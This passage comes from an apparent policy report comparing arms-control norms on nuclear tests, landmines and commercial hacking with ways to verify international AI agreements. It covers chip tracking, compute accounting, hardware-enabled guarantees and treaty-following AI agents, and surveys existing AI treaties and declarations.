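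In October 2026 the US Mission to the UN said the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The evidence does not support this. If the American charges are true, China thought it had to hide its tests and keep them small. Ten tonnes is less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and even the hundreds of tonnes that DiNanno mentioned would be only a few per cent. Governments rarely go to such trouble to evade a rule that nobody accepts. The American statement still matters as an act because, by Finnemore and Sikkink's method, a government that denies the norm exists is trying to end it, while one that excuses a test is still honouring it.

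As of October no country was openly testing. France, Britain and the United States had proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on better ways to detect small explosions, and officials from all five met in New York that month but did not say what they discussed. Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty's long delay, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, says the Trump administration's approach has now also put the voluntary pause in doubt. Both governments speak of testing only as a response to others, so the norm still holds, but it depends on each believing that the other is keeping it.

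### Landmines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined, arguing that it needed mines to defend South Korea, but for many years it behaved much like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that American forces used these mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States made no new ones, gave none to other countries until 2024, and spent more than any other country on clearing mines.

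American policy on anti-personnel mines changed more than American practice did. In 2014 Barack Obama gave up the use of these mines everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump allowed them again in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored most of the limits in 2022. In late 2024 Biden made an exception and promised mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's policy and let commanders decide where to use mines that disarm themselves after a time. The norm was real, since it restrained a superpower that had accepted no legal duty, but it was weak enough that each president could rewrite it with a memorandum.

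By the time of Hegseth's order, five members were leaving the treaty, the first countries to withdraw from it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and their exits took effect six months later. Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland intends to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

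Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow withdrawal during a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not permit either. It has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed ones that it drops from drones. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December but imposed no penalty. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, but New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, thought the word too weak.

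Realists would point out that the rule failed where armies began to want mines again. Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and a small army with a long border to defend can use them to slow an attack. The five countries also joined fairly late, Finland and Poland only in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely and giving up mines was a small sacrifice.

But Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, decided to stay. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for others to use them. Norway had hosted the conference that adopted the treaty's text, and its governments have long presented the country as a champion of disarmament. Its border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's, so it gives up less by staying. Even so, power and geography alone would not easily explain the difference,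 since Norway could have left without losing any ally's support.

The treaty and the norm have weakened together, but the order of events does not show that one caused the other to weaken. The United States began to relax its restraint when Biden sent mines to Ukraine, before the five governments announced their plans to leave the treaty, and relaxed it further after they had given notice. The war in Ukraine led to most of these decisions. Treaty membership had some effect on how governments broke with the rule. The five governments had to announce their exit, give reasons and wait six months, whereas the United States changed its policy through an internal order that a newspaper made public.

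Outside eastern Europe, the landmine ban looks stronger. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict, and 162 countries remain members. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports 1,891 of these casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. These two countries, which account for about half of the total, never joined the treaty, so the withdrawals cannot explain their casualties.

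Researchers also found signs that American forces scattered mines near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, and remains unconfirmed, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

### Hacking for commercial gain

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised each other that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The understanding had no legal force, no inspectors and no penalties. It did not cover ordinary spying, so a Chinese agency could still steal the plans of an American warship for China's navy, but not a wind turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer. China had more reason to break the promise, since its companies had more to gain from foreign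 technology. In November the leaders of the G20 endorsed the same rule.

The best-known measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in or for China. It counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in the spring of 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cites a drop of 90 per cent in two years and says China appeared to be keeping its promise.

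FireEye's own analysts were more careful about crediting the promise, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before it was made. They suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private business, which would have discouraged hackers who sold stolen secrets on the side. In 2013 FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant had traced years of thefts to a Chinese army unit. The US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers in May 2014, and by late summer 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

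The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, while the two governments were heading towards the agreement. As with the IMF members in von Stein's data, conduct changed before the signature. Chinese officials may have been preparing to keep the understanding, but it seems at least as likely that they wanted to avoid sanctions just before Xi's state visit to Washington, and that the understanding recorded a concession the threat of sanctions had already won. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also mentioned embarrassment. If he was right, the norm had some effect before anyone wrote it down, because Chinese officials would not be embarrassed by something everyone considered normal.

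The figures are incomplete because FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and those who called it in after an attack. Its count would also fall whether hackers stopped or became better at avoiding detection. FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan during the nine months after the agreement.

The restraint did not last, although the evidence for its end is weaker than the evidence for its beginning. FireEye's *Suspected Chinese Cyber Espionage Group (TEMP.Periscope) Targeting U.S. Engineering and Maritime Industries* (March 2018) described a sharp escalation by one group. Many of its targets had links to the South China Sea, so the hackers may have been after military secrets, which the understanding allowed them to steal. Later that year the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and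 American officials said China had broken its promise, which China denied.

By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly to punish China for taking American technology, so China had less to lose by resuming the hacking. Its intrusions were also becoming harder to count. Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hackers as much stealthier than they were five years earlier.

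Of the four rules, this one had the least to do with shared beliefs. The distinction between spying for security and spying for profit was an American idea, and it made little sense in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies. In Wendt's terms, China seems to have followed the rule because it was under pressure, or at most because doing so was useful at the time. It stopped when both reasons had faded.

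### Why some norms lasted longer

The table sets out three features that might explain why the norms fared so differently.

| | Would others see a breach? | Military value of a breach | Common identity among those tempted | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Using nuclear weapons** | Yes, within hours | Doubtful in every war since 1945 | Weak | No use in 81 years |
| **Testing nuclear weapons** | Large tests yes, very small ones perhaps not | Low for the United States, higher for China | Weak | Almost no tests, but disputed charges of small ones |
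| **Anti-personnel mines** | Usually | High for countries that fear a land invasion | Strong among the five that left | Long restraint, then open withdrawal |
| **Commercial hacking** | Often not, and the purpose is hard to prove | Low, though the economic value is high | Weak | A few years of apparent restraint |

Visibility matters most when governments might cheat in secret. Any use of a nuclear weapon in war would be obvious, and no government has used one since 1945. Nuclear tests can be harder to detect, and governments still dispute whether a tremor in 2020 was one. But a norm that everyone can monitor still fails when a government is ready to defend its breach in public. Visibility did not keep Poland in the mine ban, because Poland left openly.

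The military value of mines explains the timing of the withdrawals from the mine ban better than anything else. Military value also limits what anyone can conclude from nuclear non-use, because no leader since 1945 has had to give up a quick and safe victory by not using nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether the taboo would hold if a leader had that option. In the AI race, a government might face a similar temptation if it came to believe that a single secret project could win the race.

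A common identity seems to matter less than constructivists might have hoped. Bitter enemies have kept the nuclear taboo, while five members of both NATO and the EU left the mine ban together. Norway's decision to stay in the ban suggests that how a government sees its own country can matter more than what it shares with others, but this is weak evidence because Norway is only one case and its border with Russia is short. These features also overlap too much for four cases to separate their effects.

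A secret training run would be more like commercial hacking or a very small nuclear test than like the use of a nuclear weapon. Other governments might not notice it, and if they did, they might be unable to prove what it was for.

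## Whether promises about AI can be checked

Penalties deter a state from a forbidden training run only if other states learn of the run in time to respond. If nobody could detect such a run, treaties would lose their main advantage over norms, and restraint would depend on officials who thought the run was wrong. Norms need evidence too, as the dispute over small nuclear tests showed. Realists also worry that inspectors can be spies.

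### What inspectors might see

Rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save money, yet they rarely agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war. They found the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by allowing its rival to inspect.

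In one model, a deal works only if inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The repeated game described earlier can illustrate this. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 to each state and lasting breach is worth 10. A state keeps its promise if each round of cheating has at least a one-in-nine chance of exposure. Let x be the share of sensitive sites open to inspectors, and suppose they would catch a cheat with probability x/2 per round. Then x must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. Suppose also that a state which exploits what its inspectors learn gets 10 + Gx, where G is the military value of everything there is to see. It keeps the deal only if

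10 + Gx ≤ 30, or x ≤ 20/G.

If G is 40, any level of access between 0.22 and 0.5 will work. If G is 100, x cannot exceed 0.2, so no level will work, even though both states would gain from a deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only cheating, even a deal on a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. The other side would detect the cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a treaty. This weakens the breakout objection, but only where detection is almost immediate and inspectors learn little else.

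Inspections can meet resistance when they threaten to reveal too much, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

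In the 1930s, the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Limits on battleships avoided this problem because they didn't require inspectors.

Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

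### Where AI stands

Coe and Vaynman credited spy satellites with making the 1972 limits on long-range missiles possible. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) gave more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

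Vaynman and Volpe call this property distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. They also consider integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is likely to reveal many secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies they studied.

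| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

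Nuclear inspections were acceptable because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology but did not mention wider military risks. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American officials concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.

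Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose other secrets. They expect military AI to fall into it. Military and civilian systems may differ only in code that outsiders cannot read, and a government that revealed the code might expose weapons and commercial products that use it. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

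Their forecast for AI is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is in many ways closer to those than to the technologies they studied. The forecast also matters less for a limit that treats military and civilian projects alike. Coe and Vaynman made a similar point about the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A cap on all large training runs would likewise be easier to check than a cap on military runs alone, but it could also harm the civilian economy.

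AI models and the chips that train them also fall into different categories. The same model can draft a contract or help plan an air strike, and anyone who has it can copy it. Advanced AI chips are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers, and a large training run needs thousands of them. This makes them more like warships and aircraft, for which states accepted limited checks. But unlike a battleship, whose guns reveal its purpose, a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Data centres also hold companies' most valuable secrets, so integration remains high.

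For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states could ban certain AI cyberattacks and look for their effects. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for most cyberattacks, but not for a system that could escape everyone's control.

Arms control depends on politics as well as technology. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

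### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has no large undeclared AI work in known or hidden data centres. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and concentrates on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

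Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Governments would declare the chips they already had. Inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none left, and each new chip would enter a register when it was made. Existing chips are the weak point, because any missed in the first count would be missing from the register.

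Physical inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable" but notes that they require a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a plan, not yet feasible, for more demanding audits, including short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long a signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. A treaty would also need chips that resisted tampering by a government,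 which Scher and Thiergart thought would probably require better security than existing chips had.

Satellites can find the largest AI data centers. An Nvidia H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts. The power lines and cooling equipment for a site that size are easy to see from above. A site with 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts and is much harder to spot. Satellites also cannot show what the chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other checks.

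### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare each data centre's records with the work its chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. The operator lists every job, and inspectors check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a run that reached the cap would use less than 4 per cent of them. To rule out such a run, the records would have to account reliably for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time. Under PauseAI's cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a run at the cap would use about 39 per cent. Coe and Vaynman noticed the same problem with nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred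 is easier to check than a limit of zero because one hidden weapon matters less.

Inspectors could test the records by repeating parts of the declared work. If 4 per cent of the entries were false and repeating the work always exposed a false entry, a random sample of 20 entries would have a 56 per cent chance of catching at least one, and a sample of 100 would have a 98 per cent chance. But inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data centre that both countries trusted with their secrets. Baker and colleagues also list better tests for false code and data among the unsolved research problems.

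A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, though it would also prevent companies from training large models on those chips.

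Other designs record the data that passes through a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to do this where the data centre connects to the outside world. Optical splitters would copy the traffic, and a device would store a short digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data. Inspectors could later choose a sample and ask the operator to show, under secure conditions, that its records matched the fingerprints. According to the paper, a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design does not deal with hidden chips.

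*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which also records network traffic and does not require a chip that both sides trust. It would still need guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment was connected correctly. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for demonstrations that start with data centres that only run finished models. As of mid-2026, these systems were still proposals, although some of their parts, such as optical splitters, were ordinary products.

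*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track AI chips and enforce limits on them. It deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which makes the engineering easier to compare. But on Coe and Vaynman's account, a technically perfect check can still fail because a government will not let anyone install it.

### Building the checks into the hardware

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had complied would avoid the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman doubted that rivals would trust one, especially after what happened in Iraq. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a device instead. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case and observe the data and instructions going in and out. It could certify, for example, that a developer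 had trained a model with less than a set amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or the model. The missile sensor of 1987 likewise revealed only one fact.

The processor could also enforce rules. It might halt a training run above a certain size unless the developer had a licence, or require approval from several governments. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep their chips working, which would let governments change the rules as the technology changed.

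The same feature could let whoever controlled the updates shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Governments could also use the hardware only for reporting and decide on penalties themselves.

Rival governments would have to trust the hardware, which may be harder than designing it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs of countries could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart about one device in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, there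 would be about a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of them.

Some of the technology for checking promises about AI exists. Nvidia's recent chips offer confidential computing, which protects data and code while a chip is using them. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on data they did not reveal to one another. But all three wanted the test to succeed, and Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand a determined government.

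The full guarantee system is still a proposal. The technical volume in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists the sealed case and the trusted processor as future projects. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and to support only simpler rules.

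### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might report it. If N people know about the project and each has a probability p of reporting it, the probability that someone does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 200 people in a secret programme has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is only 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues in a secret programme share loyalties and fears. The vast Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, and much of Iraq's came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled in a family quarrel.

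Both surveys of verification recommend protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors interview staff. These measures need little technology and could start soon, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. The measures also depend on shared beliefs. Engineers who think a forbidden training run could endanger everyone, including their own country, are more likely to report it than those who see the rule as a foreign trick. A shared norm can therefore make a treaty easier to verify by making people more likely to report violations.

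Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other state agreeing to give them access, by recruiting staff as informants or intercepting messages. But a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a breach, which makes it harder to persuade other countries that the breach took place.

### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a state's promise into the AI agents it uses, which are systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deployed it unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for example, an agent working for an intelligence service would refuse to carry one out. If agents came to do much of AI research, they might also refuse to help with a training run that a treaty forbids.

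For this to work, agents would have to apply the treaty's text to situations its drafters had not foreseen, and follow it even when their own government did not want them to. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing the same with much more capable systems might be extremely difficult. Other states would also need evidence that the government was using these agents and had not retrained them.

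The legal conditions concern responsibility and interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not escape blame by saying the agent acted alone. This would require reading the UN International Law Commission's existing rules on state responsibility more broadly, but agents would not need to become legal persons. Agents could interpret a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, states could write special rules for agents and set up a body to settle disputes.

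The proposal resembles internalisation, since the agent would refuse without weighing the penalty. But the government that deploys the agent may not share its attitude and could give the task to a different agent or to people. Inspectors would have less to check, because they could examine how a government had set up its agents instead of watching everything the agents did, but they would still need access to some of the government's most secret systems. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies.

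### How checkable the main commitments are

Limits on AI training are the most promising case for inspection because training depends on physical chips. Inspectors could already count chips at declared sites, but nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably tell what all those chips were doing.

Human control of weapons is much harder to check. A drone may look the same whether or not an operator has to approve each strike, and a software change may be enough to remove the requirement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that hardware in military systems might one day report such settings, but they say that making sure nobody replaces this hardware during a conflict is "a very difficult problem".

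A promise to report accidents has a different weakness, because a government that reports none may have had none or may be hiding them. Foreign victims may reveal some accidents, but those inside secret programmes could remain unknown.

Confidential computing could help show that a developer released the same model it had tested. Other countries can also test a model once it is on sale, although that is too late to prevent its release. Neither method helps with a model that a government keeps secret. Scientists also still do not know how to test for many of the most important dangers.

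| Commitment | What others could check by mid-2026 | What they could not reliably check | What would have to carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training limits** | Declared chips and very large data centres | What every chip computes, and smaller hidden sites | A treaty with inspections and chip controls, backed by norms that encourage whistleblowers |
| **Human control of weapons** | Some uses after the event | Whether a person approved a particular strike | Norms within armed forces, and their own interest in keeping control |
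| **Incident notice** | Accidents that harm other countries or become public | Accidents inside secret programmes | Mutual interest and soft law, with a channel that officials use regularly |
| **Pre-release testing** | Models on public sale, and tests that outsiders may attend | Secret models, and dangers that current tests miss | Shared standards and national laws, with a treaty if states promise to withhold models that fail |

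## What states have agreed on AI, and whether it binds them

Most of the agreements that states have reached on AI are declarations that don't require reports or inspection visits. The only treaty on AI in general had not entered into force by late October 2026. The table lists the main agreements. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. The EU's AI Act is a law rather than an international agreement like the others, but the table includes it for comparison because it binds 27 countries.

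| | Legal force | Who has joined | Notable absentees | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention (2024)** | Treaty, not yet in force | 20 states and the EU have signed, and only the EU has ratified | China, India, Russia | Members' reports to a conference, once in force |
| **Bletchley Declaration (2023)** | Soft law | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | None |
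| **Seoul ministerial statement (2024)** | Soft law | 27 states and the EU | China, Russia | None |
| **Paris statement (2025)** | Soft law | About 60 signatories, including China | United States, Britain | None |
| **Delhi declaration (2026)** | Soft law | More than 80 states, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | None |
| **Political Declaration on military AI (2023)** | Soft law | Almost 60 states, led by the United States | China, India, Russia | None, though endorsers meet to compare practice |
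| **REAIM texts (2023, 2024, 2026)** | Soft law | About 60 states in 2023 and 2024, 35 in 2026 | Russia from all three, China since 2024, the United States in 2026 | None |
| **UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025)** | UN resolution that puts no duties on states | 40 experts on the panel, and a dialogue open to all UN members | The United States voted against the panel's membership | None: the panel studies AI, not states' conduct |
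| **Autonomous-weapons talks (since 2014)** | No agreement yet | 128 states | Iran, North Korea | None yet |
| **EU AI Act (2024)** | Binding EU law | 27 states | All other states, though foreign companies selling in the EU must comply | Regulators and courts that can impose fines |

### A treaty waiting for members

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

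According to LexBlog, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one does, the convention depends on the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Britain, Ukraine, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. With the EU's ratification, the last three, all very small states, and one other signatory could bring it into force. Its entry into force would therefore not show that any country with a large AI industry had accepted new duties.

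Eleven non-member states helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. Five of them (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed it. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Holy See have not, and none of the eleven has ratified it.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", a term that Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The convention has the form of a treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. Signing improves their reputation somewhat and does not yet require them to change their laws. Like signatories to the nuclear test ban, they still have a modest duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

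Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. Parliamentary votes and legal reviews take time, and governments may be wary of the conference of members that would start work once the convention took effect. The conference would interpret the text and follow how members applied it. It could not punish anyone, but over time it might develop expectations that governments found hard to ignore. The first reason fits North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026. Its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility the convention gives states and said a legal review would come before ratification.

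That flexibility is greatest in how members treat private companies. Under Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a member must apply the convention's principles to public authorities. For companies, it can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The EU and Norway have chosen the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

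Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit what the convention achieves. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted in SecurityWeek, said the convention's principles were so broad and full of caveats that they raised "serious questions" about whether anyone could enforce them effectively. Activities exempt on national security grounds must still respect international law, including human rights law, but states already have those duties, so the convention adds no new limits on how their security services use AI.

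### Declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in November 2023, mattered mostly because the United States and China both signed it, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski finds that multilateral texts like this one tend to present AI as a break with history, as inevitable, and as a balance of opportunities and risks. Governments that disagree about regulation can all agree to such language because it does not require them to take any particular action.

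At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers said they would work out thresholds at which a model's risks became severe, with proposals ready for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, leaders agreed on no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement on inclusive AI. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and contained too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States again signed the declaration, which relied on voluntary action.

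The summits could therefore set a target, as the ozone negotiators did in 1985, but could not meet it. The discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica gave governments a reason to act before the ozone deadline. But between the Seoul and Paris summits, a new American administration took office that saw AI regulation mainly as a threat to American companies.

Declarations on military AI have lost support as well. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM text in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 endorsed a second, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The text listed 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The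 Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the Hague summit. It calls on states to keep military AI within a responsible chain of command, test it thoroughly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

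The UN has the widest membership of any body working on AI governance, but its instruments are the mildest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel summarises research but doesn't tell governments what to do. It is still in the spirit of Keohane's theory, because better shared information should make it easier for governments to bargain later.

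### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI issue. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs. Informal meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 members set up a group of government experts. In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 members asked the group to formulate "elements" of an instrument by 2026. By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft was good enough to begin negotiations.

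The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of agreement would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

Real objections come mostly from countries with advanced weapons, whose participation matters most. Majority voting would therefore solve the procedural problem but would not persuade the states that want to build the weapons.

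Governments frustrated with the CCW turned to the UN General Assembly, where they could win a vote. In December 2023, 152 states, including the United States, supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, the United States voted against another resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The committee approved a further resolution in October 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states behind the call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reported. That is 84 per cent of the UN's members, but the resolution could not open negotiations in the CCW.

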